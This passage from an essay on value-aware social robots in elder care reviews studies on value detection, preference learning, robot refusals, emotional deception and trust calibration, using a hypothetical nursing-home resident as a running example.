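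The low scores understate how well the models did, partly because people disagreed with one another. For a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, the most common answer was concern for the dog's health, but only five of the 14 people gave it. In 16% of the mismatches, a model noticed more than most people had, for instance that a woman with a table full of medicines might need watching in case she took too many. In another 14%, a model correctly found nothing remarkable in one of the two pictures meant to be uneventful. If these answers had counted as correct, the average across all five models would have risen from about 32% to 52%. The experiment also used models available in May 2024 and a one-line prompt, so it is weak evidence of what a robot could notice today. It is more useful as a warning about the scoring, because a robot trained to match the majority may learn to overlook risks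 that most people miss, such as the woman taking too many medicines.

The 14 people were researchers or professors with an average age of 29, and half were Belgian. The raters in the earlier study lived mainly in Britain, South Africa, Ireland, Canada and Australia. We can learn little from either group about what an 84-year-old in a nursing home would want a robot to notice. The training text is similarly limited because it reflects some people's values much more than others'. A robot might, for example, call Mrs Huber by her first name, which many people of her age would find rude.

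Abbo and Belpaeme, in *Values in Social Robots*, propose an architecture that would make value awareness a separate part of the robot. It has three levels:

- **Bottom:** sensors and motors connect the robot to its surroundings.
- **Middle:** software combines the information and controls what the robot does.
- **Top:** a language model interprets the situation, considers which values are involved and adjusts the robot's behaviour.

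At the open door, the bottom level would supply the picture and Mrs Huber's words, the middle level would keep the robot moving towards her, and the top level should stop it. Because nobody can verify a language model's reasoning, Abbo and Belpaeme are also considering a formal model of values for the top level. That could bring back something like duty scores, with the language model supplying the facts. The design is still a plan, and the user studies to test it are yet to come.

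### Initiative to suit one person

A robot can detect that a resident looks unsteady without being able to predict whether she would like help. *RobotEQ 3.0*, a benchmark by Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can predict which actions a particular person would want from a robot. The researchers gave 20 people a questionnaire with 78 items on their background, personality, empathy, independence and trust in robots, and kept the ten whose answers differed most. Each of the ten then looked at 1,800 scenes and chose the actions they preferred from five acceptable ones.

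The score for each scene is the average of two measures. The first is 1 if the model predicts at least one action the person chose, and 0 otherwise. The second is twice the number of shared actions, divided by the number the person chose plus the number the model predicted. If Mrs Huber would like the robot to wait or to call a nurse, and the model predicts "wait", "sing" and "offer an arm", the first measure is 1 and the second is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, so the score is 0.7.

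All 18 models did better with a person's questionnaire answers than without them, by 2 to 17 percentage points. The best result rose from 65.6% to 74.8%. But Zhang and colleagues report results for the selection of answers that worked best for each combination of person and model, which makes the gain look larger than it would be for a robot with a new resident. Using the complete questionnaire sometimes gave worse results than using part of it. People with similar personalities didn't reliably make similar choices, and pairs with similar levels of extraversion tended to agree less.

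A more serious weakness is that the scoring can reward models for naming more actions, although a robot at a bedroom door has to do one thing. A program that always named all five actions would score a hit every time. Since people chose 2.24 actions on average, its total would be roughly 77% to 81%, higher than any model's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models naming more actions once they have a profile. In the study's example of a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction, the model names one action without the profile and three with it.

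Learning from past mistakes looks more useful. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model review 100 of a person's choices, find where each of five models had predicted them wrongly, and write down the lessons. With these lessons, the five models scored 1 to 9 points higher on 850 new scenes than with the best profile. Most of the ten participants had a Chinese cultural background, so a home elsewhere would need to collect its own cases, which could come from the nurse's corrections.

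### Working back from choices to values

A robot can also learn what someone values without a questionnaire, by watching what she chooses. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. A person and a robot searched a simulated town for threats, and had to balance saving time against staying unharmed. The robot gave advice, the person decided, and the robot used each decision to update its estimate of how the person weighed the two goals. The update follows Bayes' rule:

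new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of this choice if w is correct

Here w is the weight the person gives to one goal, and 1 − w is the weight of the other. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the fetching robot lets Mrs Huber choose each morning between leaving at once and resting for ten minutes, which makes her late. Let w be the weight she gives to rest, and let the robot consider only two possibilities, 0.8 and 0.2, which it thinks equally likely at first. People don't always choose what they value most. A common way to allow for this sets the chance that she rests at 1 / (1 + e^(−2(2w − 1))), which is 77% if w is 0.8 and 23% if w is 0.2. On the first morning she rests. The probability that w is 0.8 becomes

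(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.77

If she rests again on the second and third mornings, it rises to 92% and then 97%. The robot might then offer her a rest before she asks, or set off earlier so that she can rest and still arrive on time.

Bhat and colleagues compared three robots in two experiments with 54 participants in total. The first robot assumed that the person shared its priorities. The second learnt the person's priorities but used them only to predict what the person would do, and the third adopted them as its own. When the robots started with a good estimate of people's priorities, adopting them brought no clear benefit in trust or performance. When the robots started without one, participants trusted the third robot more and thought the team did better, although the team's measured performance was the same.

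The first experiment suggests that if staff ask Mrs Huber about her priorities when she moves in, the robot may gain little by inferring them. The second result is harder to interpret. Serving people's own priorities may be a benefit that the performance measure missed, but the experiment also shows that a robot can win trust by agreeing with people without improving the team's performance. A small study of searching for threats can't show how much of this applies to daily care.

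The method has a further problem in elder care, where people's choices often depend on how they feel that day. Suppose Mrs Huber hates being late but rested on those three mornings because she was dizzy. The robot would still estimate a 97% probability that she values rest over punctuality. If its designers had included dizziness in the model, and assumed that a dizzy person rests 90% of the time whatever her values, the estimate would have stayed at 50%. This correction is possible only if the designers anticipated dizziness and the robot has information that she was dizzy.

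The definition of a value also matters here. In their plan for value-aware robots, Abbo and Belpaeme define values as preferences over states of the world. This definition is convenient for software because choices reveal preferences, but under it Mrs Huber's wish to stay in bed this morning is as much a value as her determination to keep walking without help. Zhong and Schmiedel define values as what a person considers important in life, and by that definition the wish can conflict with her values. A robot that adapts to her choices would then get better at serving the wish, and might stop mentioning therapy after a bad fortnight.

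The robot should learn from the user's choices only in matters such as the time of a reminder, the length of a chat and the route to the therapy room, where a mistake does little harm and she can easily correct it. It is better to ask her directly, on a day when she has slept well, whether the robot should encourage her after she has said no.

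## Letting people see what the robot values

Suppose Mrs Huber has said, on a good day, that the robot may encourage her once after a refusal and must then leave her alone. On a bad day she can't look up that setting and can only go by what the robot says and does, and by how its face and voice make it seem. These can show her which values it serves, but a manufacturer can also design them to suggest values that have no effect on the robot's decisions.

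### Talking about a situation

The simplest way to make a robot seem to care about values is to have it mention them. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to this. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University (average age 28) each sat between two Furhat robots, which are heads with a projected face. A screen showed sets of images that stood for values, and the participant chose which of two keywords fitted each set better. Each robot then announced its choice, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The team had used an online survey to select 21 sets that fitted both keywords about equally well.

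The robots differed only in how they described pictures in a separate task. For a picture of a parent and child, one robot mentioned the smiles and said, "I like the pastel colors of this picture." The other, which the team called value-aware, said it was thinking of parenthood and added, "I believe it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you."

At the end, participants read a definition of value awareness, and 14 of the 17 (82.4%) picked the intended robot. If everyone had guessed, a result this good would occur less than 1% of the time. Participants also rated the value-aware robot as more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and looked at it slightly more than at the other robot while it was describing a picture. They gave the two robots the same average rating for care, although one had just praised being cared for.

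They didn't follow the value-aware robot more often either. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the 357 trials.

| Who disagreed with the first answer | Answers changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0 of 87 | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 3 of 106 | 2.83% |
| Only the other robot | 1 of 98 | 1.02% |
| Both robots | 15 of 66 | 22.73% |

The comparison between the two robots rests on four changed answers, so the study could easily have missed a real preference. The effect of both robots disagreeing with a participant is clearer, but a few compliant people could account for most of the 15 changes. Participants could also give way easily, because either keyword was acceptable. A study this small can't show how often Mrs Huber would give in about her therapy, but it can show that people notice when a robot talks about human experience, and that two robots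 in agreement sometimes sway young academics when the options are nearly equal.

The experiment also gives reason for caution, regardless of its size. The "value-aware" robot had no awareness of values and spoke lines the researchers had written in advance, yet a few sentences were enough for most participants to identify it as the one with values.

### Explaining and refusing

An explanation is more informative than a remark about parenthood if it gives the robot's actual reason for acting. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues summarise earlier work by Malle and Phillips on dilemmas in which both acting and doing nothing may break a norm. Robots that justified their choice with a moral principle kept more trust and drew less blame than robots that gave a correct causal account. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to make robots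 cite a principle even when it played no part in the choice.

Refusals raise a similar problem when a robot has more than one reason to refuse. Suppose a carer orders the fetching robot to remove Mrs Huber's walking frame. Obeying would be wrong, and the robot also has no gripper to lift the frame with. If it mentions only the gripper, the carer may conclude that it would otherwise have obeyed, and ask it to block the door instead. If it says only that removing the frame would be wrong, the carer may think it can lift things.

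Hanson and colleagues asked people which reasons a robot should give in such cases. Their nine commands to a small humanoid robot varied in wrongness and difficulty, ranging from pushing an empty cup onto a woman to throwing hot coffee at her. The results suggest that a refusal should consistently include the moral reason, but only sometimes the practical one. For the walking frame, the robot could say that it won't help keep Mrs Huber in her room, and add that it can't lift the frame.

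#### A question that sounds like consent

A robot can also give the wrong impression by asking a question. Many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before checking whether it would be wrong to carry it out. Suppose a curious visitor asks the robot to play back "the conversation with Mrs Huber", and the robot has recorded two. If it asks whether the visitor means Monday's or Tuesday's, it seems willing to play one of them, even if a later moral check would stop it.

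Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such questions on 58 people in the United States. Participants first watched a video of a robot called Pepper standing near computers that were running an experiment. On a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), they rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over and how permissible the robot would think it was. Next, 29 people saw a man ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other 29 saw him ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both videos, the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

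Before the second video, participants clearly thought that knocking over a computer was wrong. Afterwards, ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group, both for people's own view and for the view they attributed to the robot. The Bayes factors were 310 and 331 respectively, so the data were over 300 times more likely if the groups differed than if they didn't.

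This is strong evidence of a difference, but it is less clear that the robot's question caused it. Only one group had heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request, or hearing the idea again, might explain the change.

Their follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), deals with the first of these explanations. All 80 participants heard the same request, in which a woman or man at a desk asked Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asked whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other it said it could steal neither, because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the robot ask which box to steal rated the theft as more permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much more inclined to think the robot would find it permissible (Bayes factor about 12,900).

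The robot's reply affected how people rated the theft. But nobody rated it before watching, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal may have strengthened it. Both experiments also measured opinions right after a short video, so they can't show that anyone would behave differently the next day.

The software behind the refusal is useful in any case. It simulates each possible meaning of an instruction and checks whether the robot could and may carry it out. Its reply depends on how many meanings pass:

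- **None:** it refuses and gives a reason for each meaning.
- **One:** it says which meaning it is assuming and carries it out.
- **Several:** it asks, but mentions only the acceptable ones.

If both recordings of Mrs Huber are private, the robot refuses to play either. If one is a message she left for the visitor, the robot says it assumes the visitor wants the message, explains why it can't play the other recording, and starts the message. The robot could still play a private recording if it doesn't know the recording is private, because the check catches only actions on its list of forbidden actions.

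### Objecting to a wrong

A robot can refuse to do what someone asks, or it can rebuke them for asking. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a refusal should be harsher when the request is more seriously wrong. People usually do this by choosing between direct and indirect language, and a robot could do the same.

It probably shouldn't imitate all of it. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people online a story in which Sam and Riley build circuits with a robot. When Sam goes to the toilet, Riley asks the robot for something improper. The four requests were to tamper with a payment code, cheat at the task, bully Sam and play a harmless prank. The robot replied in one of four styles:

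- blunt and direct
- formal and direct, with apologies or an appeal to the rules
- informal and indirect, with terms of endearment or appeals to being one of the group
- so indirect that the criticism was hard to detect

Each participant watched four videos, which together covered every request and every style once. The results favoured what Mott and colleagues call bounded proportionality, the idea that a robot should adjust its reply to the seriousness of the request but use only the two direct styles. Participants found the indirect styles uncanny, irritating or at odds with good teamwork. An earlier experiment with 31 engineering students had similar results, and the larger one makes it less likely that the finding was specific to those students. But 188 of the 200 participants were in North America, and politeness varies between cultures.

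If a carer wants Mrs Huber to hurry and asks the robot to tell her, falsely, that her daughter has cancelled a visit, the robot could reply, "I won't tell her that, because it isn't true." A hint that some residents might prefer honesty would be easier to ignore and, if Mott and colleagues are right, more annoying. None of these experiments involved a robot rebuking an old person, or someone with dementia who no longer knows the rule, so a home would be wise to let the robot decline residents' requests but leave criticism of residents to staff.

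### Whether a robot that shows feeling deceives

A robot's face and voice can also suggest that it has feelings. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who work on robot ethics, argued in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that this can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone is deceived if a robot's appearance or behaviour gives them a false belief about it, whatever its makers intended.
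2. A robot that looks sad or sounds concerned leads some people to believe that it feels or understands something.
3. Today's robots feel and understand nothing of the kind.
4. So these displays deceive some people, and this is wrong when it harms them or society.

The harm may be that people trust the robot with decisions it can't handle, or that families and institutions accept it as a substitute for human care. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) adds that a user might put the robot's well-being before their own. For example, Mrs Huber might get up while dizzy to avoid disappointing it.

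Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, in *Living with Robots* (2017), take a relational view, treating emotions mainly as a way people coordinate with one another. A frown changes what the other person does, and that person's response changes what happens next. On this view, sociality lies in the interaction, so an emotional display does not have to express an inner state, and a robot that takes part in the exchange is not faking one. People don't usually feel deceived by a receptionist who smiles on a bad day, because the smile correctly signals that they may approach.

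This is a good reply to the claim that every robot smile is a lie, but it doesn't cover everything robots say. The Hyodol doll's "I waited for you all day" is a statement about the past, and it is false on any theory of emotion. Displays also create expectations that outlast the exchange. If the robot sounds worried about Mrs Huber's dizziness, she may reasonably expect it to check on her later. If it then does nothing, it has misled her even on the relational view, because the coordination has failed.

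Both sides could therefore accept a practical test of whether the robot does what a person would expect after such a display. The Sharkeys could still say that the test is too weak. A robot might pass it by checking on Mrs Huber every hour, but she might still give it the affection she would otherwise have given to a neighbour because she believed it was fond of her.

#### What older people made of it

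Van Maris and colleagues looked for signs of such deception in two retirement villages. Over four weeks, Pepper gave older residents eight talks of five to eight minutes each on the wonders of the ancient and modern world. In its emotive version, the robot spoke higher and faster when the topic was happy, with its chin up and larger arm movements, and lower and slower when it was sad. A hidden experimenter told it when to continue. Of the 14 people in the analysis, ten had four sessions with each version, in varying order, and four had only the neutral version.

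The ten accepted both versions of the robot equally well and were equally attached to both. They perceived the robot more as a social being than did the four who saw only the neutral version, but this difference could be due to luck because the team compared the groups on 13 scales. If the scales were independent, luck alone would produce at least one "significant" difference about 49% of the time (1 − 0.95¹³).

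In the interviews, after the researchers had explained what they meant by emotional deception, three participants said the robot had been deceptive. All three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have been too much like a machine. Two of them were the only participants who were highly attached to it. Most of the others said they knew it was a machine and so didn't feel deceived.

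This is mildly reassuring about short lectures for healthy people. It doesn't rule out deception, because someone who wrongly believes that a robot is sad may accept the robot just as readily as someone who doesn't. The researchers also excluded two people who scored low on a cognitive test. That made sense for a study of typical ageing, but the Sharkeys' worry is most serious for people like them.

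People can also enjoy being deceived by a robot. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that copies the street vendors who keep pulling the cone away from their customers. The 90 people in the analysis each received a toy cone once normally and once after five tricks, in random order. The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging, and the robot seemed more competent. But people felt less safe and considered the robot less reliable, less transparent and less benevolent. The length of the tricks made no clear difference.

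The drop in perceived safety may have had little to do with deception, because only the tricky robot swung a rod near people's hands. The participants were also 28 on average. Even so, Kim and colleagues expect the loss of trust to make such tricks unacceptable in health care. In a nursing home, a robot could still tell jokes or play a guessing game that a resident has agreed to, but it shouldn't pretend to leave without her.

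#### Companions that don't seem too human

Some of the most recent evidence from older adults concerns chatbots, which have no body. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes a study in which 140 people in Singapore, aged 60 to 89, talked to Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar. They were more willing to use it in daily life if it seemed authentic and if the conversation felt like one with a friend. After the researchers controlled for this closeness, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were less willing to use it.

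News reports have simplified this. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out the condition about closeness, which changes the meaning. The same team's earlier study of 32 people, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), shows why. Its coefficients for willingness to use a chatbot were 1.30 for the quality of the interaction and −0.65 for human-likeness. If making a chatbot one unit more human-like also improved the interaction by half a unit, willingness to use it would rise by 0.65 through the better interaction and fall by 0.65 directly, leaving it unchanged.

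The Singapore study also compared people's impressions of a single chatbot, rather than testing more and less human-like versions. Rüth and Eifler (2026) varied human-likeness in an experiment, and participants reported a slightly higher intention to use the more human-like chatbots. Both results can be right, but together they don't support a general rule that older people dislike human-like companions. They do suggest that a robot can be good company without claiming to be a person, which is enough for a designer who already wants to avoid false claims.

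### One sentence in three versions

Mrs Huber tells the robot that she was dizzy and asks it not to tell the nurse. She and the home have already agreed that it will always report dizziness. There are at least three ways the robot could tell her that it will report this.

| Version | What the robot says | What is true | What is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Oh, you poor thing. I'm so worried about you that I have to tell the nurse." | It will tell the nurse. | It isn't worried, and worry isn't why it tells her. |
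| Plain | "I will tell the nurse that you were dizzy." | All of it. | Nothing, but she may think that it ignored her request or is punishing her for refusing. |
| With reasons | "I can't keep this private. We agreed that I always report dizziness, because you could fall." | It will report the dizziness, and the agreement is the reason. | "We" may suggest that the robot took part in the agreement, and "because" that it understands falls. |

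The warm version hides the most. If Mrs Huber believes that the robot reports her out of worry, she may try to reassure it. But she needs to know that she can ask the home to change the list, and the version with reasons at least implies this. Replacing "we agreed" with "you and the home agreed" would make that version even more accurate.

It is also the longest, and she has hardly slept. The robot could begin with the plain sentence and give the reason when she asks or objects. It can speak slowly and gently in every version, since a calm voice helps her follow what it says without implying anything about its feelings. It could also say "That sounds like a bad night", which acknowledges what she said without claiming that the robot shares her distress.

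The reason the robot gives is true only if the agreement controls the message. If a language model writes that explanation while a separate program reports every remark about health, the robot sounds honest but misinforms Mrs Huber about how it works.

### What the law and the standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires much less than this. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people are clearly informed, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances.

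A manufacturer would have a weak argument that a robot on wheels is obviously a machine in a home where some residents have dementia. The Act's preamble also asks providers to consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It is safer for the robot to introduce itself as a machine, and to remind residents who forget. If the robot infers emotions from faces or voices, the home must also inform the people exposed to this. But the article doesn't require anyone to say that the robot has no feelings, or that a human operator is speaking through it, as happens with some current robots.

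Article 5's rules on manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025. They ban AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent.

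Suppose the robot tells Mrs Huber that it will be sad if she stays in bed. If this gets her to a singing session that she enjoys, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. The case for applying it is much stronger if the maker designed the line to overcome refusals and it gets dizzy people onto their feet. The home should reject the line either way, because it works by making her feel guilty about a disappointment the robot doesn't feel.

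IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems published in 2022, comes closer to what Mrs Huber needs. It is voluntary, so it binds a manufacturer only if a contract or regulator demands it. It sets out testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets | For the fetching robot |
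|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear account of how the system works | A leaflet in large print |
| 2 | Interactive training | A practice visit with a member of staff |
| 3 | An explanation of what it has just done, on request | "Why did you call the nurse?" |
| 4 | An explanation of what it would do in a given situation, on request | "What would you do if I told you I was dizzy?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user | Reasons offered unasked, at a length that suits her |

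The highest level is not necessarily the best for Mrs Huber, because a robot that constantly explains itself would be tiring. Level 4 is the most valuable for someone deciding whether to confide in the robot. At level 3, Mrs Huber gets an explanation only after the nurse has heard about her dizziness, but at level 4 she can find out what the robot would do before she tells it anything.

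## Earning trust that the robot deserves

Even if the robot tells Mrs Huber what it would do with news of a dizzy spell, she still has to decide whether to believe it. If she then confides in the robot, she makes herself vulnerable to what it does next. Some philosophers call this trust, while others insist it can only be reliance. Designers should build somewhat different robots depending on which view they take.

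### Whether anyone can trust a robot

People can't guard everything they care about all the time, so they have to leave some of it in the care of others. Baier started from this fact in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) and separated trust from mere reliance. Trust, for Baier, includes an expectation of good will. A person who trusts a friend with a secret is betrayed if the friend passes it on, while a person who relies on a lift, which has no good will, is only disappointed when it breaks down.

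Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to artificial intelligence. In Ryan's definition, one person (A) trusts another (B) to do something if five things hold:

1. A is confident that B will do it.
2. A believes that B is competent to do it.
3. A is vulnerable to what B does.
4. A may feel betrayed if B fails.
5. A thinks that B will act out of good will towards A, or out of a commitment to their relationship.

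AI can satisfy the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability, but Ryan argues that it can't satisfy the other two, because it feels nothing and can't be responsible for what it does. We can only predict its behavior from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him to treat them well, but would be unwise to trust him.

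On this view, trust should be placed in the people and companies behind the machine. If the robot promises Mrs Huber that it will keep their conversation private and then sends the transcript to the nurses' station, it has malfunctioned, and the people who let it make that promise have betrayed her. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from those people.

Coeckelbergh, who defended "virtual" blame for robots, also argues that people can have a kind of virtual trust in a robot that appears to them as a social partner, even if it lacks the inner states that trust between humans involves. Trust often grows within a relationship before anyone weighs the evidence. If the robot has walked Mrs Huber to therapy every Tuesday for three months, she probably doesn't review its record before setting off. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced.

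Several philosophers and social scientists take positions in between. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, agree that a robot can't betray anyone or commit itself to anyone in return. They suggest studying trust more broadly, as a practical way of engaging with a situation without first reflecting on it. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, hold that care robots can deserve limited trust, but not the kind that belongs to close personal relationships. They propose thinking about trust in teams of humans and robots. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) is more cautious, concluding that people treat social robots as trustworthy but shouldn't trust them for now, because the robots may do harm and responsibility gaps may follow.

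Ryan is right about what a current robot can offer, and Coeckelbergh is right that people respond to more than its record. There is some evidence for each view. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* (2026) describes a study in which people saw a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction but judged the same mistake by an expressive robot more like a breach of social rules. A resident might therefore feel betrayed by an expressive robot, even though it can't betray her. But Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* points out that the participants were young Western men and the robot's mistakes were all conversational. Older people may think differently. *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* reports that questionnaires with words such as "sincere" and "moral" didn't fit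 how older adults thought about trusting a household robot.

The two views lead to different advice for a designer:

| Design choice | If people can only rely on the robot | If trust grows within the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Leave out signs of affection and good will | Use a friendly manner, but only as far as the robot's conduct lives up to it |
| Information for residents | Say how often it gets things wrong and who answers for it | Also keep its behaviour steady, because residents come to expect it |
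| After a failure | A responsible person explains and apologises | The robot also acknowledges the failure to the resident |

For a nursing home, the most useful focus is the team of humans and robots. Mrs Huber's willingness to confide in the robot should depend on its software, the nurse who reads its messages and the manager who decides what it reports. A designer can accept this without deciding whether her attitude to the robot itself counts as trust.

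### What affects trust, and how much of it to want

Trusting a robot's performance means expecting it to do its job, such as finding the right room at the right time. Trusting it as a social partner means expecting it to treat someone decently, for instance by accepting a refusal. A person can have the first kind of trust without the second. Mrs Huber may be sure that the robot can find the way, but also sure that it will pass on whatever she tells it.

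In 2011, Hancock, Billings and colleagues combined the early experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They grouped the influences on trust by whether they came from the human, the robot or the surroundings. In the studies that reported correlations, the average correlation with trust was 0.24 for robot factors, 0.11 for the surroundings and 0.09 for human factors. Among the robot factors, the correlation was 0.34 for performance but only 0.03 for attributes such as appearance and personality. In the experiments that deliberately varied one of these factors, trust differed by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

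A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34²), so most of it remains unexplained. The number of studies was also small. In an update ten years later, Hancock and colleagues kept the three groups, with "context" replacing the surroundings, and found factors in each that significantly affect trust. The low figure for human factors therefore doesn't mean that all of a home's residents will respond alike.

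Some things that raise trust in a robot are unrelated to whether it deserves that trust. In *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* (2025), the children who trusted the robot most were those who had hugged it. Hugging may well comfort a child in hospital, but it isn't evidence that the robot's information is correct.

Designers should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Lee and See (2004) made the standard case for this in *Trust in Automation*. People who trust a machine too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little give up help that would have worked. Lee and See added that good trust is also specific, meaning that people distinguish between a machine's functions and between the occasions on which they use it.

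Suppose the robot announces the right appointment time in 98 of 100 cases but recognises only 70 of 100 remarks about symptoms. Mrs Huber's trust is well calibrated if she normally goes to her appointments when the robot announces them but tells the nurse about her dizziness herself. If she trusted the robot equally for both tasks, she would rely on it too much for reporting symptoms or too little for appointments.

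### Following a robot that may be wrong

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust. A robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions, although they could have left the way they came in. In small follow-up tests, most people didn't take the familiar way out even when the robot pointed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

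This result is striking even for a small study. If fewer than 89% of such people would follow the robot, the chance that all 26 participants would do so is below 5%. It is less clear whom they trusted, because they were taking part in a university study and may have assumed that the researchers would not let a dangerous robot guide them. Ryan would say that they trusted the researchers and merely relied on the robot. Residents of a nursing home could likewise assume that the manager would never have allowed a bad robot into the home.

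In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had 40 people interact in a home with a companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as throwing away unopened letters or pouring orange juice on a plant. People judged the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. That depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result.

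Later tests support the same conclusion. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), showed people brief images in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases. Two robots that agreed with each other also swayed some young academics in the experiment on conformity. These results show that a robot can change people's minds even when its advice is useless, though not that people always obey robots.

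#### When the robot contradicts someone's memory

In the test most relevant to elder care, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (*Who Should I Believe?*, 2025) showed 176 people a video of a talking robot head that manages a family's health care. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers it being due at five. The participants, whose average age was 41, imagined themselves as the user and decided what to do.

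The researchers made four versions of the video. An open robot explained where its information came from and showed the record, while a less open one only stated the time. A sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured, while a less sociable one gave only the necessary facts.

Of the 176 people, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered one, and ten chose neither. Among those who picked one of the two times, 68% sided with the robot. Neither openness nor sociability significantly affected this choice or any of five trust ratings.

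Openness did change how people explained the disagreement:

| Most likely reason | Less open robot | Open robot | Share who still followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% | 46% |

With a less open robot, half the participants blamed the user's memory. The worry is that Mrs Huber might start to doubt a good memory because the robot sounds certain. The open robot gave people another explanation to consider by mentioning a change made through a shared family account.

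The study was too small to show whether openness affects what people do. Of those who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the less open robot and 63% followed the open one. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with openness lowering the share who followed the robot by as much as 25 percentage points or raising it by about 3.

Wang and colleagues say the participants tended to overtrust the robot. This description is only partly justified, because nobody in the video establishes which time is correct, and a robot with an up-to-date schedule may know better than someone who has just come home. The 16 people who thought the robot was probably at fault and followed it anyway are better evidence of overtrust. But they were deciding about a fictional medicine, and a real patient might have called a pharmacist.

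### Why kindness doesn't make up for mistakes

*Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a warm manner protects a faulty robot from bad ratings. The study involved 17 people whose average age was 73. A small humanoid robot told each of them to take a daytime food supplement. For ten people, it pointed to the night-time pill and then corrected itself. The warm version of the robot offered a handshake, responded to the person's mood and apologised with a hand on its chest. The cold version was polite but impersonal.

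| Robot | Average trust (1 to 5) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, no mistake | 4.11 | 3 |
| Cold, no mistake | 3.33 | 4 |
| Warm, mistake | 3.12 | 4 |
| Cold, mistake | 3.11 | 6 |

Warmth was associated with higher trust when the robot made no mistake, but not when it made one. But the groups were so small that one enthusiastic person could have produced much of this pattern. Overall, trust averaged 3.67 without a mistake and 3.12 with one. Chance could easily explain this gap, which is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Each person met only one version of the robot, so the study can't show that anyone's trust fell.

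Later accounts make the result sound firmer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, Masala and Giorgi (2025), who both worked on the original study, describe the task as giving medication and say that the mistake significantly reduced trust. But participants were told not to swallow anything, and the original article reports no significance test for trust. The study is a useful pilot with pretend supplements, but it can't show how a patient would react to a real medication error.

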